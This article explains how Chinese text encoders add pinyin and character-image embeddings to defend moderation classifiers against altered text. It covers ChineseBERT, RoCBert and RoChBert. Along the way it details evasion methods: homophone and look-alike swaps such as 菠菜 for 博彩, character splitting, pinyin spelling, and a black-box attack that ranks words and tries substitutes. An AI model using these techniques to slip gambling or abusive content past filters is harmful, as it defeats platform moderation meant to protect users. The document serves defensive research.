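# Chinese language encoders with pinyin and character-image embeddings as a defence against altered text

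## How Chinese text is altered to mislead classifiers, and why ordinary encoders miss it

Chinese language encoders with pinyin and glyph embeddings are neural networks that turn Chinese text into vectors (lists of numbers) using each character's identity, sound and shape. An ordinary encoder uses only the identity. Online platforms run classifiers on top of encoders to filter out spam, pornography, abuse and gambling advertisements, and people try to evade these filters by replacing characters with others that sound or look similar. Adding sound and shape to the encoder's input is one proposed defence. ChineseBERT (2021) does this, and RoCBert and RoChBert (both 2022) specifically target altered text.

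Such alterations are common. Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, labelled 50,000 user messages from an online conversation platform and found that about 2,000 were toxic, 90% of them in altered form. In July 2022, the social media platform Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and "misspelled" words, according to the news article excerpted in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. Researchers still treat the problem as open for today's much larger models. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for shape-level disguises in text that language models moderate.

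### Characters, sounds and components

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, writes out that syllable and marks its tone, or pitch pattern, with an accent. Tone distinguishes words, so 妈 (mā) is "mother", 麻 (má) is "hemp", 马 (mǎ) is "horse" and 骂 (mà) is "to scold".

Mandarin has more than 10,000 characters but only about 1,300 syllables counting tones, or a little over 400 ignoring them. Most characters therefore have homophones, and a writer who accepts a different tone has far more substitutes to choose from. In one dictionary of 7,785 characters, 131 are pronounced yi in some tone.

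About a tenth of the characters in that dictionary have more than one pronunciation. 还 is huán when it means "to pay back" and hái when it means "still". An IOU with this character in front of a debt of 4,000 yuan led to a lawsuit, because the sentence could mean either that the borrower had repaid the sum or that he still owed it. Software that converts characters into pinyin has to choose the pronunciation from context, and it can choose the wrong one.

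Chinese characters are made of components, which are made of strokes. Most characters pair a component related to the meaning with one related to the sound. For example, 波 (bō, "wave") has the water component 氵 on the left and 皮 (pí) on the right. 皮 closely matched the sound of 波 when the character came into use, but matches it poorly now. Characters that share a sound component tend to look alike, and many still sound alike, so swapping one for another can preserve both appearance and sound. But pronunciations have changed too much for anyone to work out a character's sound reliably from its written form. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* that a Chinese model can use pronunciation only if its designers encode it explicitly.

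### One advertisement, three swapped characters

*RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) opens with a gambling advertisement that replaces 博彩 ("gambling") with 菠菜 ("spinach"), and 微 ("tiny") with 薇, a plant name. The second swap probably hides contact details, since 微 is the first character of 微信, the Chinese name of the messaging app WeChat.

| Original | Replacement | What stays the same | What changes |
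|---|---|---|---|
| 博 (bó) | 菠 (bō) | the letters "bo" | tone and shape |
| 彩 (cǎi) | 菜 (cài) | the letters "cai" and the component 采 | tone and the rest of the shape |
| 微 (wēi) | 薇 (wēi) | letters, tone and the whole of 微 | a grass component on top |

A Chinese reader understands this with little effort. The altered word is still pronounced "bocai", with slightly wrong tones, and spinach makes no sense in an offer to place bets, so the reader infers the intended word. Zhang and colleagues explain that a character's pronunciation and shape both carry clues to its meaning, so a substitute that keeps either one hardly disturbs understanding. Attackers of Chinese classifiers therefore prefer such substitutes to the synonyms common in attacks on English ones.

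Homophone and look-alike substitution are only two of the ways to alter Chinese text. Su and colleagues generate nine types of change, including splitting a character into parts (彩 would become 采彡), spelling it in pinyin ("bocai"), and inserting, deleting or transposing characters. They also combine changes, so a pinyin spelling can become "boca1", with a digit replacing the last letter. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) adds two more: removing part of a character, as when 池塘 ("pond") loses its water component and becomes 也塘, and replacing a simplified character with its traditional form, such as 乐 with 樂. Native speakers can usually still follow a sentence after either change.

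### What the encoder receives

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern that most Chinese encoders follow. The encoder starts from a vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens with an identity number for each. Google's Chinese version of BERT has 21,128 entries, and an ordinary character has an entry of its own. Software replaces every character in the text with its number and uses the number to pick one column out of a large table. That column, 768 learned numbers in the standard size of the model, is the token embedding. In symbols, the *i*-th character becomes a vector x<sub>i</sub> that has 21,128 places and holds a 1 at the character's number and 0 everywhere else. Its embedding is

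e<sub>i</sub> = M x<sub>i</sub>,

where M is the table. The encoder adds a vector for the character's position in the text. Twelve layers then recompute the vector at each position, and every layer mixes in information from all the other positions.

The numbers in M and in the layers come from training in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of unlabelled text. The training program picks 15% of the positions at random and replaces the tokens at most of these with a blank marker. The model predicts each original token's identity number from the surrounding text, and the program adjusts the model's numbers to make the right answer more probable. In fine-tuning, developers add a small classification layer on top of the encoder and continue training on labelled examples, here advertisements marked "gambling" or "harmless". The layer takes a vector C that summarises the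 whole text, multiplies it by a table of weights W and turns the result into one probability per label, softmax(CWᵀ). Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results by fine-tuning the pretrained model for no more than an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a processor that Google rents out for such work.

The numbering and the lookup contain no information about sound or shape. Suppose 微 is number 2,500 and 薇 is number 5,900 (both numbers are invented). These numbers only select a column, so the model would have worked just as well if the list had been shuffled before pretraining. The vectors x for any two different characters are √2 apart, so at this stage 微 is no closer to 薇 than to 牛 (niú, "cow"). Pretraining doesn't take similarity into account either. When 微 is the hidden character, it penalises the model as much for putting probability on 薇 as for putting it on 牛.

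Pretraining structures the embeddings according to how words are used. 博彩 appears near words for casinos and lotteries, while 菠菜 appears near words for vegetables and cooking, and their vectors reflect this. Replacing 博彩 with 菠菜 therefore removes the strongest sign of gambling and adds evidence that the text is a recipe. An ordinary encoder can connect the two words only through examples. If its training text contains enough advertisements that use 菠菜 to mean gambling, it can learn that use as it learns any other. Much of the later disagreement about pinyin and glyph embeddings is about how far such examples can replace them.

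Replacing only a few characters can mislead an ordinary encoder. In an early experiment, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to sort Chinese news headlines into 14 categories, and it classified 91.8% correctly. Their attack then replaced an average of 1.6 characters per headline, and accuracy fell to zero. One headline reported that five youths had robbed a shop and killed its female owner. When 女 ("female") was replaced with 庾, a surname, the classifier moved the story from society news to entertainment. In the training data, 庾 had occurred only in entertainment news, as part of a celebrity's name. Replacing two characters at random changed the classifier's decision in only 4% of cases, so an attacker has to find the particular characters it relies on heavily.

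Wang and colleagues' attack had full access to the model's internal numbers and chose replacement characters whose embeddings were close to those of the originals, whether or not the characters sounded or looked alike. The result therefore shows that character swaps can defeat BERT, but not how well homophones in particular can defeat it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people could still classify the altered texts. Ten native-speaking students chose between two labels for each of 50 intact and 50 altered descriptions of financial accounts on WeChat. They were right 84% of the time on the intact texts and 80% on the altered ones, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. This is decent evidence that light alteration leaves a text readable. It is weaker evidence about heavy alteration, because the attack changed only two or three characters in descriptions that averaged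 94, and a student who guessed would have scored 50%.

Ordinary encoders of this kind are still widely used. Hugging Face listed 783,846 downloads of Google's Chinese BERT (*bert-base-chinese*) for a single month in mid-2026.

### How researchers score an attack

Take an invented test set of 200 advertisements and messages. The classifier labels 180 of them correctly before anyone tampers with them, so its clean accuracy is 180/200, or 90%. An attacker now works on those 180 and manages to change the decision on 108. The attack success rate is 108/180, or 60%. The classifier still gets 72 of the original 200 right, which makes its accuracy under attack 36%. As long as the attacker tries only texts that the classifier had right to begin with, the three figures obey a simple relation:

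accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

With the invented figures, 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36.

The amount of alteration also matters, because an attacker who may rewrite everything will nearly always succeed but will often leave nonsense behind. Zhang and colleagues therefore report an unlimited success rate, which counts every successful attack, and a limited one, which counts only those that alter at most 20% of the text. If 45 of the 108 successful attacks altered more than that, the unlimited rate would stay at 60% and the limited rate would be 63/180, or 35%. The three swaps in the gambling example would be exactly 20% of a 15-character advertisement, but 25% of a 12-character one, which is over the cap. Su and colleagues also allow at most 20%, but they report accuracy under attack, which is high when the defence works, whereas the attack success rate is low. Scores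 from the two papers therefore have to be converted before they can be compared.

The attacks in the main studies are black-box, meaning that the attacker sees the model's outputs but not its internal numbers. The outputs are enough to find the characters that most affect the classification. One method that Zhang and colleagues use, adapted from an English attack called TextBugger, deletes the words of a sentence one at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. For the gambling advertisement, deleting 博彩 would presumably cause the largest drop. The attack then tries up to 40 substitutes of similar sound or shape for that word and keeps a good one. If the label is still "gambling", it moves to the next most important word, perhaps one containing 微, and continues until the label changes or no words are left.

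### What is in dispute

Su et al. and Zhang et al. both report large gains against attacks like these, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text in most tasks. Three aspects of such gains remain contested.

A model might connect 菠菜 (spinach) with 博彩 (gambling) because its input includes the pinyin "bocai" for both words, or because its developers trained it on thousands of altered texts. RoCBert and RoChBert combine added information on sound and shape with training on altered text, so we can't tell from their headline scores which of the two is responsible for the results.

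It is also unclear whether the gains hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. An attacker who learns that a filter compares pronunciations can stop using homophones and instead use characters that look like the originals but sound different.

The third is whether the gains extend to types of alteration that are absent from the model's pretraining and fine-tuning data. Protection against 菠菜 may help little once advertisers split 彩 into 采彡 or put a symbol between 博 and 彩. Zhang and colleagues designed RoChBert for substitutions by sound and shape and left both of those alterations to future work, arguing that simple rules can filter them out.

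## The case for adding sound and shape to the input: ChineseBERT

Encoder pretraining was first designed for English, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *ChineseBERT* that it therefore leaves out the shape and sound of Chinese characters. The water component 氵 in 液 ("liquid"), 河 ("river") and 湖 ("lake") hints at their meaning. Sound distinguishes the meanings of characters with several pronunciations. For example, 乐 is yuè when it means "music" and lè when it means "happy". Its identity number and picture are the same in both uses, and only the pinyin differs.

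Sun and colleagues added sound and shape to ChineseBERT's input to help it understand ordinary text, and they tested it on six kinds of language task using only unaltered text. Others later treated the model as a possible defence against altered text. In the RoChBert paper, Zhang and colleagues cite it as a Chinese-specific method in a passage on defences, but say that such work aims mainly at unaltered text and does little for robustness. They compared ChineseBERT with their own model, as did Su and colleagues, who developed RoCBert.

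The two uses require opposite things of the pinyin embedding. Separating the meanings of 乐 requires two different vectors for one character, while catching 菠菜 ("spinach") used in place of 博彩 ("gambling") requires similar vectors for different characters. A single design can do both in principle, but success at separating meanings is not evidence that it can catch substitutions.

### Earlier work with character pictures

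Several groups had already fed images of characters into convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across their input. The results were uneven: Sun and colleagues note that this early work brought no consistent improvement across tasks. *Glyce* (2019), four of whose authors later worked on ChineseBERT, blamed the lack of pictorial evidence in the characters and the poor performance of standard vision networks on character images. Its remedies were to add historical scripts, such as those on ancient bronzes and seals, to design a network specially for characters, and to train that network on classifying the images as a side task. Combined with BERT, this reached an F1 score of 81.6 on OntoNotes, a test of finding names of people, places and other entities in text. BERT alone scored 1.5 points less. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the entities and few of its finds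 are wrong.)

*GlyphCRM* (2021) appeared at almost the same time as ChineseBERT and went further, dropping the token embedding and representing text purely as a sequence of character images. ChineseBERT instead adds sound and shape to the token embedding. Its scale was new compared with Glyce, since Sun and colleagues built the extra information into pretraining on billions of characters.

### How ChineseBERT builds a character's vector

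ChineseBERT computes three vectors of equal length for each character (768 numbers in the standard-size model). The token embedding c comes from a learned table, as in BERT.

The glyph embedding g starts from three pictures of the character, in the print typeface FangSong, the semi-cursive XingKai and the ancient clerical style LiShu. Each picture has 24 × 24 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. The model joins the pixel values into one list and passes it through a fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The list has 24 × 24 × 3 = 1,728 values, which matches the layer's input size in *modeling_glycebert.py*, the program file that defines the model (Sun, 2020). The paper gives the length as 2,352, which cannot be right because it would fit pictures of 28 × 28 pixels.

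The file also shows that ChineseBERT uses a character's identity number to fetch stored pixels from a second table, with one row per vocabulary entry, and never processes the text itself as an image. Each character therefore has the same picture wherever it occurs. The table has about 21,000 rows of 1,728 values, or some 36 million numbers, which account for most of the difference between the 147 million parameters that Sun and colleagues list for the model and the roughly 110 million of an ordinary BERT of the same depth. Nothing in the file freezes the pixel values, so further training can change the stored pictures. PaddlePaddle's *Source code for paddlenlp.transformers.chinesebert.modeling* (2021), a version for another software library, follows the same steps but creates the picture table without loading any fonts, so the contents have to come from the saved model.

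For the pinyin embedding p, a program called pypinyin first chooses a pronunciation for each character with the help of the surrounding text. It writes the pronunciation as letters followed by a symbol for the tone, and pads the result to eight places with dashes. 微 (wēi) becomes

w, e, i, 1, –, –, –, –.

The model replaces each of the eight symbols with a learned vector of 128 numbers, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>8</sub>. A convolution of width 2 then goes through the seven pairs of neighbouring symbols. It has 768 filters, each of which gives every pair a score, and the model keeps only the highest score from each filter (this step is called max-pooling). The *k*-th number in the pinyin embedding is therefore

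p<sub>k</sub> = max<sub>j = 1,…,7</sub> (u<sub>k</sub> · s<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>k</sub> · s<sub>j+1</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>),

where u<sub>k</sub>, v<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the learned weights of filter *k*. Taking the maximum means that p always has 768 numbers, however long the syllable is.

Fusion comes last. The model joins the three vectors end to end into a list of 2,304 numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix:

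e = W[c; g; p].

The code also adds a constant vector, which doesn't affect what follows. The result e replaces BERT's token embedding. The model adds the position vector, rescales the sum and passes it to the same kind of layers as BERT, 12 in the standard size and 24 in the large one.

Because ChineseBERT's input has a different structure, developers cannot start from an existing BERT and have to pretrain from scratch. Zhang and colleagues, whose RoChBert avoids that step, also object that ChineseBERT has to look up pinyin and pictures every time it processes a text, which they say makes it very slow.

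### Pretraining

Sun and colleagues took their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept the best tenth or so, about 4 billion Chinese characters, and trained the standard model for 500,000 steps. Like BERT, the model learned to predict hidden text, but the training program usually hid whole words because single characters can be too easy. A reader who sees 紫禁 followed by a blank can easily guess 城, which completes the name of the Forbidden City.

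The program hides 80% of the words or characters that ChineseBERT has to predict, leaves 10% unchanged and replaces 10% with random ones. The model still has to predict the original at the replaced positions, so it gets some practice in recovering from wrong characters, which it needs for altered text. But a random replacement hardly ever sounds or looks like the original, so its pinyin and image don't help the model recover it. If the replacements were homophones, the model could learn to use the pinyin of the wrong character to predict the right one.

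### Results on unaltered text

ChineseBERT did well by the standards of 2021. For each test, the table compares the standard-size model's score with the best score that Sun and colleagues list for another encoder of that size.

| Test | Measure | ChineseBERT | Best other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about legal texts (CJRC) | exact answers, % | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| Entities in Weibo posts | F1 | 69.02 | 68.15 |
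| Entities in OntoNotes | F1 | 81.65 | 80.87 |
| Short news in 15 classes (TNEWS) | accuracy, % | 58.95 | 58.33 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | accuracy, % | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Positive or negative reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | accuracy, % | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (BQ Corpus) | accuracy, % | 85.2 | 85.3 |

The margins are below one point on every test except the legal questions, and negligible on the last two. The competing models were also trained on different text with different schedules, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that pinyin and pictures help. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves for RoChBert, plain BERT scored slightly higher than ChineseBERT on the reviews, at 95.33% against 95.25%.

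The ablation, which removes parts of the model to measure their contribution, is better evidence. Sun and colleagues pretrained versions without the glyph embedding, without the pinyin embedding and without both, keeping the data, number of steps and model size the same. They then fine-tuned each version to recognise entities in OntoNotes.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ChineseBERT | 80.03 | 83.33 | 81.65 |
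| Without glyph embedding | 77.67 | 82.75 | 80.13 |
| Without pinyin embedding | 77.54 | 83.65 | 80.48 |
| Without both | 78.22 | 81.37 | 79.76 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's finds that are correct, with recall, the share of true entities that it finds. Adding both embeddings to the bare version raises F1 by 1.89 points. Adding only pinyin raises it by 0.37 and adding only character images raises it by 0.72. These separate gains total 1.09, well short of 1.89, so sound and shape may reinforce each other. But part of the pattern could be chance, because Sun and colleagues report one score per version, on one task, and don't indicate how much scores vary between training runs. I conclude only that the embeddings probably help somewhat with entity recognition in clean text.

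Sun and colleagues also suggest that sound and shape steady training, so that the model needs fewer labelled examples. They fine-tuned on random samples of 10% to 90% of the OntoNotes training data, five times for each size, and ChineseBERT scored highest at every size. But its lead was small below 30% of the data and grew above that. If the embeddings made up for missing examples, the lead should have been largest with the least data. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the glyph and pinyin embeddings themselves need enough data to train properly.

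### What happens to the vector when a character changes

None of these results involves a disguised word, but the fusion formula makes it possible to work out what a disguise does to the input. Split W into the blocks that multiply c, g and p. If an attacker replaces one character with another, the fused vector changes by

Δe = W<sub>c</sub>Δc + W<sub>g</sub>Δg + W<sub>p</sub>Δp,

where Δ stands for the replacement's value minus the original's. For a homophone with the same tone, Δp is zero and the last term vanishes. The other two terms remain. Keeping the sound part fixed does nothing to shrink them, and nothing in the training limits their size either. Pretraining penalises wrong predictions, and fine-tuning penalises wrong labels. Neither penalises a large distance between the fused vectors of two characters that sound the same.

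微 and 薇 have the same pinyin, so the pinyin embedding p is the same for both. Their token embeddings differ because the two characters occur in different texts. Their images differ more than a human reader might expect, because the strokes of 微 sit below the grass component in 薇 and so fall on different pixels. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel and no built-in way to recognise a shape that has moved.

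Even convolutional networks, which tolerate shifts better, can miss similarities between characters. Zhang and colleagues report that the network used to build an earlier map of similar characters classed 微 and 薇 as dissimilar and placed 微 closer to 徵, which has the same left-middle-right layout.

With 博彩 and 菠菜 the tones change as well, so all three terms are in play for both characters. The pairs of symbols that enter the pinyin convolution show how much of the sound survives:

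| Swap | Pairs in the original | Pairs in the replacement | Pairs that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 微 → 薇 | we, ei, i1, 1–, –– | we, ei, i1, 1–, –– | none |
| 博 → 菠 | bo, o2, 2–, –– | bo, o1, 1–, –– | the two with the tone |
| 彩 → 菜 | ca, ai, i3, 3–, –– | ca, ai, i4, 4–, –– | the two with the tone |

If a filter's highest score comes from "bo" for both 博 and 菠, its output is the same for both characters. The output can differ only if the highest score for at least one of them comes from a pair that includes the tone. The swap therefore changes the pinyin embedding, but part of it may well stay the same, and the size of that part depends on what the filters have learned.

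ChineseBERT could resist character swaps even if they change e, because its later layers could learn to pick out the part of e that comes from pinyin and rely on that. Fine-tuning on ordinary gambling advertisements adjusts the whole model at once, so some of the link between "bocai" and gambling may well pass through the pinyin part. But training on unaltered text gives the model little reason to rely on pinyin. The identity number already determines the picture, and it determines the pinyin too, except for characters with several pronunciations, so a classifier that relies almost entirely on c can do very well until somebody swaps the characters.

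Describing a character by its components instead of its pixels solves the problem of moving strokes more directly. *StyleBERT* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses two such descriptions along with the token and pinyin embeddings. The first is the five-stroke code, a typing system that assigns components to 26 letters. 国 ("country") has three components and becomes "lgy". About 1,600 components share the 26 letters, so the code loses a lot of detail. The second description therefore gives each component its own number. The model then concatenates all the embeddings and fuses them with a linear layer, much as ChineseBERT does, so the argument about Δe applies here too.

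StyleBERT's results don't show whether components work better than pictures. Lv and colleagues claim that splitting characters into components is more expressive than using different fonts, but they report no ablation and don't compare StyleBERT with ChineseBERT. In their tests, again all on unaltered text, StyleBERT came first on some tasks, such as question matching, but behind an encoder called MacBERT on others, such as reading comprehension.

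### What the embeddings contain, and whether the model uses it

*Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured what ChineseBERT had actually learned, as opposed to what its design permits. This is a different group from the one behind RoChBert. They took the vectors of two characters from a pretrained model, before any of its layers had mixed in context, and trained a small network to answer a yes-or-no question about the pair. If the network succeeds on new pairs, the vectors must contain the relevant information.

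The shape test was to decide whether one character is a component of the other, as 尔 is of 称. Accuracy was 75.5% with vectors from ChineseBERT, 75.2% with those from BERT and 75.9% with those from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure; guessing would give 50%. ChineseBERT's pictures thus brought no measurable advantage. BERT scored well above chance even though it receives no pictures. A likely reason is that components often relate to meaning, which is also why Sun and colleagues added pictures. Characters that share components therefore tend to occur in similar texts, and a model can learn some of this from usage alone. However, the test is only a rough stand-in for visual similarity, as the researchers acknowledge.

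The results were different for sound, where the task was to tell whether two characters have the same pinyin, ignoring tone. Vectors from the other models hardly beat guessing, while ChineseBERT's did clearly better. The pinyin embedding therefore supplies information that ordinary pretraining does not, which supports the half of Sun and colleagues' case that concerns sound.

The same researchers also tested whether the model uses the information it has, with sentences in which learners of Chinese had written a wrong character. They first hid the wrong character and kept the sentences for which the model ranked some incorrect character above the right one. Then they put the learner's character back and counted how often this shifted the model towards the right one. A model that uses sound and shape should benefit from seeing the learner's character, since a wrong character often sounds or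 looks like the intended one.

| Training on spelling correction | BERT | ChineseBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| Only on swaps absent from the test | 41.7% | 40.3% |
| On the standard data, with nearly all of the test's swaps | 92.1% | 96.8% |

ChineseBERT made no better use of the misspelled characters than BERT did, except when its training data contained almost all the swaps in the test (799 of the 824 pairs of wrong and right characters). Even then, its lead over BERT was small compared with how much both models improved. The errors were learners' slips rather than deliberate disguises, and the task was to restore characters rather than classify texts. Still, the result fits the fusion argument well, because ChineseBERT had pinyin in its input but did little with it without relevant training examples.

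PLOME, a spelling-correction model, was pretrained on text in which some characters had been replaced with similar ones. It scored 80.8% even when its later training left out the swaps used in the test. The researchers suspect that it had memorised many of these swaps during pretraining, but PLOME also learns to predict pronunciations, which may explain part of the score.

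## The case for pretraining on altered text: RoCBert

Su and colleagues developed RoCBert at WeChat AI. They argue that an encoder needs altered text throughout pretraining as well as vectors for sound and shape, so that it learns to use those vectors before fine-tuning.

PLOME had already done part of this for spelling correction. RoCBert extends the idea to nine types of alteration. It also adds a training objective that pushes the encoder to give an altered sentence nearly the same vector as the original.

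### The argument for starting early

Two common defences don't change pretraining. A platform can run a spelling corrector on each message before classifying it, or use adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the fine-tuning data. Su and colleagues object that correctors work poorly on disguises unlike the errors they were built for, and that their mistakes carry over to the classifier. They concede that adversarial training helps a lot, but point out that it "peeps" at the attack used in the test. A real platform can't do this because it doesn't know the next attack in advance.

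A later finding lends this some support. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* reports that large language models fine-tuned on a small number of altered toxic texts may "overcorrect" and flag many normal texts as toxic. A plausible reason is that the models learn to treat alteration itself as a sign of toxicity. RoCBert's pretraining alters text whether or not it is toxic, so it shouldn't teach that association. But the finding concerns small fine-tuning sets and a different kind of model, and a larger set that included altered harmless texts might also avoid the problem.

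In *Learning from Mistakes*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training usually protects against the specific errors in its training data, while real attacks keep changing. They prefer a corrector that rewrites the whole text and trains on its own wrong outputs. Their objection also applies to RoCBert, which moves the altered examples to pretraining but still generates them from a fixed list of rules.

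Su and colleagues' answer is, in effect, to pretrain on a long list of alterations. Feng and colleagues' results suggest why the length matters. In their text-correction tests, PLOME reached an F1 score of 59.7 on text with characters spelled out in pinyin, compared with 33.0 for BERT. On text with characters split into parts, PLOME scored only 3.2, compared with 54.4 for BERT. Pretraining on one family of errors evidently didn't prepare PLOME for another, although the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause.

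### How the generator alters a sentence

RoCBert's altered text comes from a program that first decides how many characters to change, then chooses the characters, and finally alters them.

The program changes about 15% of the characters on average, and it varies this share randomly so that the encoder trains on both lightly and heavily altered sentences. Su and colleagues give the example of an 11-character sentence about Kobe. At 15%, an average of 0.15 × 11 = 1.65 characters would be altered, so the program will mostly change one or two. The 20% cap in their tests would allow two changes in a sentence of this length, so the training examples are about as heavily altered as the test texts.

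The program picks informative characters more often than others. In the gambling advertisement, 博 and 彩 would be picked more often than a grammatical particle. This imitates real attackers, who target the words a classifier relies on. It also avoids wasting training on harmless changes, since random swaps rarely mislead BERT.

Each chosen character then goes through one or more alterations, which include synonyms besides the types already described. After each step there is a 30% chance of another on top of it, so the probability of exactly *k* steps is

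P(k) = 0.7 × 0.3<sup>k−1</sup>.

An altered character in the Kobe sentence thus has a 70% chance of taking one step, a 21% chance of two and a 9% chance of more. The average is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 steps. If the program alters two characters independently, the chance that at least one of them takes more than one step is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

Several alterations applied in sequence can produce text very different from the original character. The first might replace 博 (bó) with 菠 (bō), and the second might split 菠 into 艹 and 波. The result no longer looks like 博, and only 波 (bō) preserves the sound, with a stray 艹 beside it. A defence that compares characters one by one would have to rejoin 艹 and 波 before it could match 菠 to 博 by sound.

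The wrong characters in ChineseBERT's pretraining are random, but many of those in RoCBert's keep the sound or shape of the original. RoCBert's encoder can therefore reduce its errors by learning to use sound and shape.

How much of the pretraining text was altered is less clear. The training command that Su and colleagues published with their code sets the share of characters to alter at 0.15, but it also contains a "sentence attack ratio" of 0.1. The notes on the command don't explain this ratio further, but if it means the program alters only one sentence in ten, most of the text stays intact.

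### Pictures from a separate network

The glyph embedding comes from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. Su and colleagues first trained it on character images and then froze it, so RoCBert's own pretraining could not change its weights. ChineseBERT, by contrast, learns its picture layer along with everything else, from text that seldom requires the pictures. A network trained on images separately can supply useful shape features from the start. In Su and colleagues' small-scale comparison, skipping the image training did slightly more harm than leaving out the pictures altogether.

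A frozen network always produces the same output for the same picture, so it only has to process each character once. The published code therefore reads the results from a file, which holds 512 numbers for each of 24,858 entries. The total is about 12.7 million numbers, roughly a third as many as in ChineseBERT's table of raw pixels.

### Where sound and shape enter

ChineseBERT fuses sound and shape with the token embedding before the first layer. At that point, the vector for 菠 is the same in a recipe and in a gambling advertisement, apart from its position. RoCBert adds the sound and shape vectors later and only once, at layer 1 in the standard-size model and at layer 3 in the large one. By then, the vector for 菠 contains some information from the surrounding characters. If the surrounding text is about placing bets, the model can give more weight to the sound of 菠 and less to its usual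 meaning.

Su and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They say that with fusion at the input, the model has to weigh the features using only a "bag of words", without context. Fusion in much later layers also did worse, presumably because too few layers remained to use the added information. Updating the vectors at a single layer adds very little computation.

The downloadable RoCBert combines its vectors differently from the model in the paper. Its settings on Hugging Face, the site that distributes it, specify joining the vectors at the input, and MindNLP's *roc_bert*, a version of the code for another software library, shows the steps. The program joins 768 numbers for the token, 512 for the shape and 768 for the pronunciation into a list of 2,048, which a linear layer reduces to 768. ChineseBERT fuses its vectors in a similar way. In Su and colleagues' small-scale comparison,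 joining the vectors scored up to one point below inserting them at layer 1, so the difference between the download and the paper's model is probably minor.

MindNLP's code can also make RoCBert look weaker in such tests than it is. If a developer passes in only the identity numbers, the program sets every character's sound and shape numbers to zero without a warning, so the encoder gets no information on sound or shape. An attack tool written for ordinary BERT could easily cause this.

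### Do the letters of a syllable identify it?

RoCBert's pinyin embedding is simpler than ChineseBERT's. It has no convolution and just adds up one learned vector for each letter:

p(cai) = v<sub>c</sub> + v<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>.

Su and colleagues count about 400 letter combinations, which implies that they leave out the tones. This helps with the gambling advertisement, where all three swaps keep the same letters and so leave the pinyin embedding unchanged. In ChineseBERT, two of the swaps could alter the pinyin embedding because they change the tone.

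However, a sum is the same in any order, so the embedding for "guo" is identical to the one for "gou". Su and colleagues suggest that this hardly matters, because the letters alone can usually identify a syllable. That is easy to check against the full list of Mandarin syllables. If rare syllables such as "dia" and "eng" count, but dialect forms and slang do not, there are 28 pairs with the same letters:

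| Difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| uo / ou | duo–dou, tuo–tou, nuo–nou, luo–lou, guo–gou, kuo–kou, huo–hou, zhuo–zhou, chuo–chou, shuo–shou, ruo–rou, zuo–zou, cuo–cou, suo–sou |
| ie / ei | bie–bei, pie–pei, mie–mei, die–dei, nie–nei, lie–lei |
| ia / ai | dia–dai, lia–lai |
| iu / ui | diu–dui |
| Consonant at the other end | an–na, en–ne, er–re, ang–gan, eng–gen |

These 56 syllables are about one in seven of the total, so "usually" is fair, but the exceptions include very common words. 国 (guó, "country") has the same pinyin embedding as 狗 (gǒu, "dog"), and 说 (shuō, "to say") has the same one as 手 (shǒu, "hand").

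The practical damage is probably small. The token and glyph embeddings still distinguish 国 from 狗, and the model only receives a false hint that the two sound alike. Su and colleagues also tried a convolution, which accounts for letter order, but it brought no improvement.

The downloadable model avoids the problem in a different way. Instead of summing letters, its code looks up each pronunciation in a table of 910 entries, so "guo" and "gou" can have unrelated vectors. However, similar pronunciations no longer start out with similar vectors. A letter sum gives "zong" and "zhong" similar vectors from the start because they share four letters. This is useful because many speakers pronounce them alike. With a table, the model has to learn the resemblance from examples. The table has too many entries for toneless syllables alone, so it may also separate tones. If it does, 博 and 菠 would have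 separate vectors too, and the model would depend on its altered training text to connect them.

### Pulling altered sentences towards their originals

RoCBert's second objective penalises a large distance between the vectors of a text and its disguised version, which ChineseBERT's training does not do. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two versions of the same item and dissimilar vectors to different items.

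Take a batch of sentences and an altered version of each. Let h<sub>i</sub> be the encoder's vector for sentence *i*, and a<sub>j</sub> its vector for the altered version of sentence *j*. The similarity s of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The loss for sentence *i*, which training tries to make small, is

L<sub>i</sub> = −log [ exp(s(h<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s(h<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>)/τ) ].

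The fraction is the probability of picking the right altered sentence from the batch. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity count. RoCBert sets τ to 0.01, so the formula multiplies every similarity by 100.

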